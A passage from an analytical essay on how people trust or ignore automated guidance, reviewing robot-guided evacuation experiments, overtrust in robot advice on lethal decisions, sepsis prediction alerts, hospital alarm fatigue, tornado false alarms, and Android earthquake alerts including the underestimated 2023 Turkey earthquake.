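The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who used the robot in the first round and whose second choice the researchers analysed.

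| | After the robot led well | After the robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Money:** used it again | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| **Money:** said they trusted it | 24 of 30 | 24 of 60 |
| **Emergency:** used it again | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| **Emergency:** said they trusted it | 27 of 30 | 22 of 60 |

A single failure lowered reported trust by 53 percentage points in both experiments. Use of the robot fell by roughly 50 points in the simulated emergency, but by only 30 points when money was at stake. In the experiment with money, use fell by 17 points even after the robot had worked perfectly, mostly because some people wanted to try the maze themselves. The 13-point difference between the robots that failed and the one that worked could be due to chance.

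With money at stake, people often used a robot they didn't trust. Of the 42 who went back to a robot that had failed, 20 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they went back out of curiosity.

The odds can't explain the difference between the two experiments. Participants in both saw examples in which a good robot brought success, a bad one brought failure, and people without a robot did about half as well as those with a good one. Someone who cared only about the outcome should have used the robot whenever they thought it was probably good. Robinette and colleagues conclude that money is a poor substitute for danger in this kind of research, because people also want to save time or have fun. That is plausible, though the emergency robot also looked different, with waving arms and a sign.

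They also argue that people took the emergency seriously. One participant wrote, "Burning building, needed to get out." But few people in a real fire would follow a robot out of curiosity, and 13 of the 31 people (42%) who returned to a failed robot in the emergency mentioned curiosity, compared with 15 of the 42 (36%) who did so with money at stake.

In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, and participants didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped both behaviours from the main experiments because they wanted failures that people would recognise. The sharp fall in trust was therefore a response to failures that were easy to see, and guide robots in real buildings may fail less obviously.

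### Why the building and the screen disagree

One difference is that in the mazes the robot had failed to find the exit, the same task people needed it for next, while in the real building it had failed to find a conference room. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. The two sets of results are compatible if people judge a guide by how well it leads them out.

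But this can't be the full explanation. In the same researchers' online office simulation, the robot's only mistake was also a detour on the way to a meeting room. Only 24% of people followed it afterwards, compared with all 13 in the real building.

The maze and the staged fire also presented the choice differently. Maze participants were asked on screen whether they wanted a robot, and could refuse with one click. Volunteers in the real building opened a door onto smoke and found the robot already pointing. They had to decide at once, and following it was the easiest thing to do. In this respect the staged fire is closer to a real one, because evacuees are seldom asked whether they want directions.

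People in the mazes should also have had more reason to use a robot than people in the building. They had never seen the maze before and did not know where its only exit was, while the Georgia Tech volunteers had walked in through a marked door. Yet about half of the maze participants stopped using a robot after it failed, and 30% declined a robot's help in the emergency before they had seen it do anything. Some explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives.

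### A fire and a gunman in virtual reality

Staging a fire with a real robot is expensive. The robot has to navigate reliably, and the emergency has to convince volunteers without hurting them and satisfy an ethics board. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues turned to virtual reality because they wanted to test many more factors than they could afford to test in person. Alan Wagner had worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, and Colin Holbrook studies human decision-making at the University of California, Merced.

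*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, described the test in 2023. A participant meets a real robot in the laboratory, then puts on a headset and sees virtual copies of the robot and the room. A virtual lift takes them to a first campus building, where the robot gives a tour, reminds them that they can go wherever they like, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. The robot explains that they can leave by any exit they see, and at the end it asks them to choose one and lead the way out.

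In the second building the robot gets lost twice and admits it. Then the participant hears shots and screams, and sees someone die and others run out through nearby exits. The participant could also hide behind a large whiteboard in the room. The robot asks the participant to follow it, makes a series of bad suggestions, and finally heads for a distant exit near the gunman.

The team later added a fire, and published results from about 300 students in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (Hong, 2026) describes the team's efforts to make the simulation feel real. The virtual laboratory included a copy of the red stapler on the real desk. A device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke, and a heater blew hot air at them. For the simulated shooting, the team recorded its own screams and breaking glass.

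After the robot made two mistakes and acknowledged them, 59% of participants followed it past a safe exit or hiding place and towards the fire or gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports nearly three in five. The share was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that looked less human. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if each group had only about 100 people.

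In the 2023 experiment, the robot for a separate group announced the emergency, said that it would power down, and shut off without giving directions. Every participant in this group went to safety or hid. Because they were in the same building with the same exits as the participants who received directions, the comparison is the best evidence in this field that a robot's directions can cause people to do something dangerous.

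The study is weaker evidence that people overlook a robot's mistakes. In the design that Holbrook and colleagues published, the robot gets lost in every condition, so no group met a faultless robot. If 95% of people would have followed a faultless robot, the two errors reduced that share substantially and many participants learned from what they saw, but if only 60% would have, the errors made almost no difference.

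Participants had also agreed to take part in something that might include a life-threatening emergency, so a gunman would have surprised them less than smoke surprised the Georgia Tech volunteers. That might explain why fewer of them followed the robot. Alternatively, the four in ten who didn't follow it may have recognised that walking towards gunfire is much more dangerous than walking to the back of a building.

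A robot can also do harm by keeping people where they are. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook says that more than half of the participants in one of his laboratory's studies delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Recorded messages also delayed people from leaving in the office tower fire that Kuligowski and Hoskins studied.

### How well virtual emergencies match staged ones

Virtual reality seems to be a good substitute for a staged fire. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated a physical experiment in a virtual reality headset. In both versions, a robot led people to a room where they read an article until a fire alarm sounded, and then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit when familiar ones were nearby. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in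 the robot were similar in both versions.

That result makes it less likely that the UC Merced figures are peculiar to headsets. But it compares one staged emergency with another. If people in both follow the robot because they assume that no researcher would let them get hurt, the two versions will produce the same results, and both will be wrong about real fires. Nobody has a record of how people respond to a guide robot in a real fire, and *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) considers experiments in real emergencies impractical.

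### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook's group has also tested whether people defer to a robot when they are not escaping danger. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants looked at ambiguous images, decided whether they showed enemy combatants or civilians, and chose whether to kill the people shown. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong.

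Random advice is useless, but participants didn't know the advice was random, so following it was not necessarily unreasonable. Suppose a person is right with probability p, an adviser is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the person are p(1 − r) to r(1 − p). The person therefore has reason to switch only if r is greater than p. A participant who found the images very hard and guessed that the robot was somewhat better at them acted consistently with that guess by accepting the robot's answer.

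The guess was wrong, and the mistake could lead to bad decisions. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, but gives way in two out of every three random disagreements, will be right in only 43% of those disagreements, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin.

Telling people that a machine "could be wrong" does not help much with this decision, because even good advisers can be wrong. People need to know whether the machine is wrong more often than they are. Participants in the evacuation studies had less reason to follow the robot, since they could see exits and flames for themselves and did not have to rely on an unclear image.

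### Stress, authority and the sign on the robot

The UC Merced researchers attribute their results partly to stress. According to Hong, they think extreme stress narrows what people notice and consider, and strengthens the urge to rely on others. But participants whose robot shut down were in the same emergency, and all of them found an exit or a hiding place, so stress alone did not keep them from noticing a way out. Stress might still make a frightened person focus on whatever is giving directions. If so, participants who followed the robot should have spent less time looking at exit signs than the others did, which the team could check because the headsets can track people's eyes.

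Stress isn't necessary for deference either, since participants in the threat-identification experiments were in no danger themselves and still gave way to a robot.

GTRI's researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". It had an official-looking sign, it seemed to belong to the building, and it had been in charge of the volunteers since they arrived. Holbrook makes a similar suggestion about people who feel "no longer personally responsible because the robot is 'in charge.'" This idea also fits Skitka's flight simulator experiment, in which students who felt that an aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors.

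The broken-robot study doesn't clearly count against authority, because the volunteers could reasonably have concluded that somebody had fixed the robot. The experimenter, who outranks a robot, had said that it didn't work, but the volunteers next saw it lit up and pointing.

The words "Emergency Guide Robot" might also have encouraged trust by suggesting that the robot knew where the fire was. Wagner thinks that people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do", and a sign like that would reinforce this belief. Robinette wondered whether parents would leave a baby with a robot that carried a "child-care robot" sign. But the label can't be the main cause, because the robot in the emergency maze also carried emergency signs, and half of the people it failed would not use it again. At UC Merced, the robots introduced themselves as guides to new campus buildings, which did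 not imply any expertise in dealing with a gunman.

### Robots as companions

Social affiliation is the urge to stay close to others under threat, and the UC Merced team believes it becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. The humanoid robot's 20-point advantage and the team's finding that people who liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger both support this view. However, the finding about liking robots is only a correlation, and people who like robots may also think robots are more competent.

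Human likeness still explains less than half of the effect. Almost nobody would have gone towards the danger without a robot, judging by the group whose robot shut down. The less humanlike robot led 49% of people towards the danger, and a human shape added another 20 percentage points. In the threat-identification experiments, a physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and the most humanlike of several virtual robots earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike. In the experiment by Ayaz and colleagues, an expressive manner did not protect Pepper from the effects of its errors, although the participants had nothing to flee from.

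If affiliation were the main cause, people should also have wanted to stay with other people. But in the simulated shooting at UC Merced, several virtual people ran for the nearby exits, and many participants went the other way with the robot. In earlier simulations by Wagner's group, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Perhaps the UC Merced participants preferred to stay with the robot because they had spent several minutes alone with it on a tour, whereas the crowd were strangers.

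*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. More people followed the robot when it offered an explanation, even one that contained no information. They seem to have responded to the robot as they would to a person, rather than judging it as a machine, though an explanation might also make a robot seem more sophisticated than it is.

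### Did they think they were in danger?

Everyone in these experiments knew they were taking part in research. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Georgia Tech researchers considered whether volunteers had felt no real danger, had followed the robot to be polite, or had thought they needed to follow it to complete the experiment. Any of these would undermine the conclusion that the volunteers trusted the robot. A volunteer who was sure the university would keep them safe was not trusting the robot in Lee and See's sense.

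Holbrook and colleagues designed their test to rule out some of this. They gave participants practice at ignoring the robot and going where they liked, which makes it hard to argue that people thought the simulation required them to follow. The researchers also cite the participants whose robot shut down as evidence that people took the danger seriously, but this is less convincing. Someone who is playing along with a simulation will run away when there is nobody to follow, and will follow when the guide says "follow me", because the story seems to call for it in both cases.

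On the other hand, volunteers who were only playing along would presumably have gone wherever the Georgia Tech robot pointed. At least some balked at the dark room, so they were paying attention to more than the robot's instructions. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a virtual injury would hurt. If people follow the robot just as often when a mistake is painful, it will be much harder to argue that they felt perfectly safe.

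### The comparison that is missing

Most of these explanations predict that people will follow the robot in the experiments done so far. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it supports if fewer people follow |
|---|---|
| Keep the robot's role but remove the words from its side | The label |
| Have a robot with no official role, such as a cleaning robot, give the directions | Authority |
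| Offer the same two exits with no smoke or alarm | Stress |
| Replace the robot with a lit arrow that points to the same exit | Social affiliation |
| Make a wrong choice painful or costly | Belief that the researchers will keep people safe |

The arrow is probably the most useful of these. If nearly everyone at Georgia Tech would also have followed an arrow to the back exit, the experiment was about how people use emergency signs, and it would be a mistake to draw lessons about robots from it. The comparison would also remove politeness as a motive, since people have no reason to be polite to an arrow. It wouldn't show whether people followed the arrow because they thought the building's managers knew best or because they thought the experimenters did, but the painful version would help with that.

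A simpler control would give volunteers no guidance. All the conditions that GTRI describes included the robot, so nobody knows how many of those volunteers would have walked through the smoke to the door they came in by without it. It may well have been most of them, since evacuees usually prefer a familiar entrance. An early simulation by two members of the team, Robinette and Howard, did include a scenario without a robot, one of seven that each of 15 volunteers completed. UC Merced's shutdown condition is closer to a control without guidance, but it isn't a true one, because the robot announced an emergency before it shut down and participants lacked only its directions.

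Researchers who study human bystanders do run this kind of control. For *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, a team at Brown University tested 150 people one at a time, some in a real room and some in a virtual copy. In one condition, the fire alarm simply sounded while the participant was busy with a task. Larger samples are also possible. For *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues tested 112 unsuspecting people, nearly three times as many as in the Georgia Tech study, by setting off a smoke alarm while a real robot offered to lead them to a distant exit.

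### When the robot is right

The robots at Georgia Tech and UC Merced never gave good directions in the emergency. Such an experiment can reveal overtrust but not distrust, because everyone who ignores the robot appears to have judged well, including any who would have ignored a good robot too. In the mazes, where the robot might have given good directions, the 30% of people who turned it down in the emergency lost whatever help it could have given them.

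Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts, since people follow humanlike ones more readily. Whether that would save lives depends on how often the robot is right. Suppose that 60% of people would escape from a building unaided, that everyone who follows a correct robot escapes, and that nobody who follows a mistaken one does. The table uses the UC Merced figures for how many people follow each kind of robot.

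| Robot is right | Escape with the less humanlike robot | Escape with the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 75% | 81% |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 53% |

A humanoid robot is better than a less persuasive one if it is right more often than people would be without it, and worse otherwise. In the UC Merced building, everyone found safety unaided, so even a perfect robot could not have helped. In a large, smoky and unfamiliar building, a robot might help a great deal, and making it less persuasive would repeat the problem it was meant to solve, which is that people ignore fire alarms.

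Robinette told R&D World that robots should detect their own errors and tell people when not to trust them. Shutting down would be a crude way to do this. It worked for everyone at UC Merced, but the exits in that building were easy to see, and the researchers decided when the robot would shut down. A robot that has wrong information about where the exit is, like the one that stopped in a corner of the maze, has no way to determine that it should shut down.

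## What the records of working warning systems show

Hospitals, weather services and phone companies keep records of the warnings they send, and some also record how people responded. The people in these records faced real hazards, and most did not know that anyone would study what they did. But researchers could seldom decide at random who got a warning, so it is often hard to tell what difference the warning made.

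### Two alarms for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses. Hundreds of American hospitals therefore use software that scans electronic patient records and alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis or may soon develop it.

One widely used model comes from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) followed its use at five hospitals for two years in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving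 Adoption for TREWS*. The two probabilities in the table are calculated from the studies' counts.

| | Epic's first model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Share with sepsis | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Share flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sepsis cases missed | 67% | 18% |
| Probability of sepsis after an alert | 12% | 25% |
| Probability of sepsis without an alert | 5.4% | 0.4% |
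| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | Not measured | 89% |

An alert from Epic's model roughly doubled the probability that a patient had sepsis. Without an alert, the probability fell only from 6.6% to 5.4%, which gave doctors almost no reason to feel reassured. A TREWS alert raised the probability about twelvefold, and without an alert it fell to a fifth of its initial value.

The gap between the two systems is probably smaller than it looks. The Michigan researchers left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, while the TREWS figures include them. Of the 8,033 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged, only 3,775 got their alert before any antibiotic order and then received antibiotics within a day. Doctors had probably started treating many of the others before the alert.

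In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data partly learns to recognise that a doctor is worried. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites figures that fit this account. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, Epic's model scored 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that half of the alerts on patients with sepsis in two county emergency departments came after the sepsis had begun.

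An alarm that depends on the doctor's own suspicions adds little independent evidence. At Michigan, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. This means about one in 38 patients who set off an alert stood to gain from it.

### Which alerts doctors believed

Doctors and other senior clinicians who opened a TREWS alert could record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. They did so for 89% of alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that clinicians in earlier studies of such tools typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. Mirugwe cites one large hospital system where staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. A doctor can read an alert and go to the patient without clicking anything, so these percentages may understate how often doctors paid attention.

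Doctors agreed with 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Based on a calculation from the published counts, they confirmed 71% of alerts on patients who later met the study's criteria for sepsis and about a quarter of alerts on patients who did not. Their judgement therefore added information, as a second source should, but it also lost some of the alerts' benefit, because they dismissed 29% of the correct ones. Some of the patients in the second group whose alerts they confirmed may have had early sepsis that prompt treatment stopped before it met the criteria, so those confirmations are not necessarily automation bias.

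Doctors were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. But those who had recently used the system were 22% more likely to respond. Henry and colleagues think familiarity may have made the system seem easier to use or more accurate, although people who liked it from the start would also have used it more.

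Doctors more often dismissed correct alerts when the patient lacked the usual symptoms or was very ill in other ways. That is reasonable, since the evidence for sepsis is weaker in such cases, but unfortunate, because an alert is most useful when the doctor would not otherwise have thought of sepsis. Doctors also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night, even after adjustment for the patients' condition, possibly because of workload.

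TREWS also failed to flag 1,772 patients with sepsis. The log does not show whether any doctor took the lack of an alert as a reason not to worry about them. Hospital records show compliance, because somebody opens the alert or orders a drug, but they usually don't show reliance, since nobody writes down that they did not examine a patient because there was no alert.

### Whether the alerts saved lives

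Adams and colleagues published the main study of outcomes with TREWS in 2022. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Henry and colleagues found that when doctors confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when doctors dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time.

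Both comparisons include only patients who had alerts, and compare those whose doctors responded with those whose doctors did not. A doctor who confirms an alert within minutes may already have suspected sepsis and been about to order antibiotics. Researchers can adjust for the patient's age, symptoms and test results, but not for a suspicion that the doctor never wrote down. Some of the 18% is therefore probably due to having an attentive doctor or an obvious case.

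Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs an alert avoids this problem, but hospitals also improve for other reasons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients in the English National Health Service and found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. After allowing for trends that had begun earlier, the researchers found a significant reduction at only two of the three hospital groups that had introduced it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that Verma and colleagues found lower mortality after a hospital introduced a machine-learning tool, but that their estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect when they added a comparison group.

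In a study included in the same review, Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose risk scores fell just above an alarm's threshold with patients just below it. The two groups were nearly alike, but only those above the threshold set off the alarm. Those patients less often needed an escalation in care, such as a transfer to intensive care. The comparison comes close to showing what would have happened without the alert, though only for patients near the threshold.

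Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested electronic sepsis screening in a randomised trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. According to NEJM Journal Watch, each ward switched on the screening at a different, randomly chosen time between 2019 and 2021. The crude alarm went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports lower mortality with screening among the 60,055 patients.

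A simple alert can save lives. The Saudi hospitals had trained their staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert, which may have mattered as much as the alert itself. Every ward went without screening first and used it later, and the pandemic arrived partway through, so the result depends heavily on the researchers' adjustment for time. It's still the strongest evidence here that a sepsis alert changes patients' outcomes.

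### What changed by 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model at the same sensitivity. The required threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

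The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour before getting one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

Hospitals had also come to depend on these models. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions without showing staff any alerts, but could not because the hospitals needed them for patient care. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

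A doctor who gets an alert wants to know whether that alert means sepsis now. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that the answer depends heavily on how alerts are counted. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at three hospitals near Boston. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, but 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, which would probably have helped.

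Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the sepsis model became little better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alert, which then muted the correct one. A nurse on such a ward would hear fewer alarms, but would have less reason to assume that a patient without an alarm was not developing sepsis.

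In April 2026 the FDA cleared a commercial version of TREWS. According to its label, the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it. This instruction is less helpful to doctors when a patient has no flag.

### Alarms at the bedside

Sepsis alerts are a small part of what hospital staff hear. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only on a screen, but about 187 per bed per day made a sound, or one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

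People who hear this many alarms answer them slowly, turn them down or stop noticing them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Some of this behaviour may be good judgement rather than inattention, and response times alone don't show which.

Hospitals cause some of the excess alerts themselves. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined a children's intensive care unit in Michigan where sepsis alerts went off more than twice as often as staff wanted. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. If a nurse in a hurry did not complete the follow-up form exactly as the software required, the alert stayed active and produced more alerts.

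One remedy is to have a person screen alarms before they reach the doctor. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, sepsis alerts went to nurses, who passed about 55% of them on to doctors. Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get timely antibiotics. Again, though, nurses presumably passed on the clearer cases, which doctors might have treated quickly anyway.

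### Why people ignore fire alarms

A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but someone who hears a fire alarm at home often has nothing comparable to check, and the alarm doesn't show where the fire is or whether there is one.

In *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000), Guylène Proulx, who filmed the apartment drills in the 1990s, set out the main reasons people stay put. Some cannot hear the alarm well, some do not recognise the sound as a fire alarm, and others have lost confidence in it after too many nuisance alarms. Only the last reason is distrust, so reducing nuisance alarms would fix only part of the problem.

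Even people who recognise the alarm usually look for confirmation before they leave, which sociologists call milling. They look out of the window, phone a neighbour, check whether others are leaving and discuss what the noise might mean. Researchers have found milling after many kinds of warning, including those for floods and hurricanes, and it accounts for much of the delay between a warning and protective action.

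Milling is a search for a second source, which is a good idea in principle. It goes wrong when people take one another's hesitation as evidence that there is no danger, because the others may only be waiting too. Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes an experiment in which smoke came through a vent into a waiting room. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the researchers, ignored the smoke, only 10% did.

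An alarm can shorten people's search for information by supplying it. A voice message can name the hazard, its location and the action to take, and a warden on each floor can answer questions. But residents who no longer need to look for themselves will depend more on whoever writes the message, as occupants did in the office tower fire that Kuligowski and Hoskins studied.

### Do false alarms make tornadoes deadlier?

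About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they are a natural place to look for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. Two well-known studies reach opposite conclusions.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, with other measured factors held constant.

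*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compares the answers of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, collected in four surveys, with each county's warning record. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county. Neither the real rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

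If people don't know their local false-alarm rate, it may not affect their behaviour, and some other feature of these areas may explain the deaths. For example, tornadoes that form quickly or at night may be harder both to forecast and to survive. Alternatively, people may respond to false alarms without being able to report a percentage, much as someone can learn to distrust a colleague without keeping count. The surveys also rely on what people say they do, and few respondents will have had a tornado hit their street.

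The official definition of a false alarm may partly explain the lack of correlation that Lim and colleagues found. Forecasters count a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area. Most tornadoes are at most a few hundred metres wide, so nearly everyone who receives a correct warning sees no tornado. And a resident who sheltered from violent hail may not consider a warning false even if no tornado touched down. A county's record can therefore be very different from the experience of any one person in it.

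I would put more weight on deaths than on survey answers, but the comparison between areas leaves too much unexplained to settle the matter.

Forecasters have to choose a threshold for issuing warnings. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Kevin Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Simmons saw merit in this, but in the 2009 paper false alarms and shorter notice had effects on casualties of about the same size, so the trade might not reduce casualties overall.

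### Two billion phones as an earthquake detector

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system sends warnings on a much larger scale. It uses each phone's accelerometer, the small motion sensor that also controls screen rotation. When an earthquake starts, the phones nearest to it detect the first, weaker waves and signal Google's servers. The servers compare signals from many phones, because a single shaking phone may have fallen off a table. They estimate the earthquake's location and size, then alert phones that the stronger waves have not yet reached.

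Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system at Google, explains in an interview with Harvard University (2026) that it cannot predict earthquakes. It can still warn people because a phone signal travels faster than a seismic wave. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take nearly half a minute to reach a town 100 kilometres away. If detection takes five seconds, that town could get more than 20 seconds' warning, while anyone within about 18 kilometres would get none.

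*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and sent alerts in 98 countries. An editor's summary published with the paper in *Science* says the system increased the number of people with access to earthquake warnings tenfold, to 2.5 billion. By March 2024 it had issued 1,279 alerts, three of which were false, according to Live Science. Thunderstorms set off two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once set off the third.

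Google also surveyed people who had received an alert, and Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* gives the results from more than 1.5 million responses. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%. 84% said they would trust the system more next time. If those figures cover the same respondents, at least 48% would trust it more although it had not warned them before the shaking. They seem to have gained trust because the system correctly detected the earthquake, even when the alert came too late to be useful.

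Some reports misread the survey as measuring how often the system failed to warn people. Live Science wrote that 85% of people who experienced an earthquake received an alert, but the paper found that 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking, which is a positive predictive value. The survey cannot measure missed warnings because its questionnaire came with the alert and so reached only people who had received one.

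### The alert that did not come

An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Turkey at 4.17am on 6 February 2023. It and a second earthquake that followed killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey and Syria. The BBC reported in July 2025 that Google sent 469 of its highest-level alerts for the first earthquake, when it could have sent them to about 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre, giving them up to 35 seconds of warning.

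The phones had detected the earthquake, but Google's software estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. A very large earthquake takes about a minute to unfold, and in its first seconds it can look much like a small one. About half a million people got a lower-level alert instead of the higher-level one, which takes over the screen and sounds even when the phone is on silent. The lower-level alert does neither, so it was of little use to people who were asleep.

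Google's researchers later changed the software and reran the event. In the simulation, the new version sent the highest-level alert to 10 million people.

The published record counts the disaster in Turkey as a detection, not a miss, because the 312 earthquakes a month that the system detected range in magnitude from 1.9 to "M 7.8 in Türkiye". The disaster is not among the three false alerts, and almost nobody who needed the stronger warning could have answered the survey about it. Earthquakes this large are very rare, so there have been few chances to test the corrected software on one.

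Android's alert system did well in a more moderate earthquake, which struck off Marmara Ereğlisi in north-western Turkey in 2025 with a magnitude of 6.2. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people, with 90% true positives and 99% precision. The median warning time was 56 seconds, but that was for weak shaking. People who get almost a minute's warning are usually about 200 kilometres from the source and in little danger. Those closer to the source need the warning most but have less time to act on it.

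Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* presents Google's phone alerts as a supplement to official warnings. It also says that many of the most earthquake-prone regions have no network of seismic stations on which to base an official warning. In those regions, the phone alerts are the only warning. People can't check an alert against another phone either, because a single estimate on Google's servers determines what all the phones display.

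For an individual, a missed earthquake alert is less dangerous than a dead smoke alarm. Few people take extra risks because their phone hasn't warned them of an earthquake, so most are no worse off than if Google's alert system did not exist. Governments are more likely to forgo other protection because of it. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the American Pacific Northwest, asked in the BBC's report whether some places would decide they didn't need to build a warning system because Google already had. A country that decided this would have no second system that might judge an earthquake's magnitude correctly when Google's did not.

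### When doctors work without the machine again

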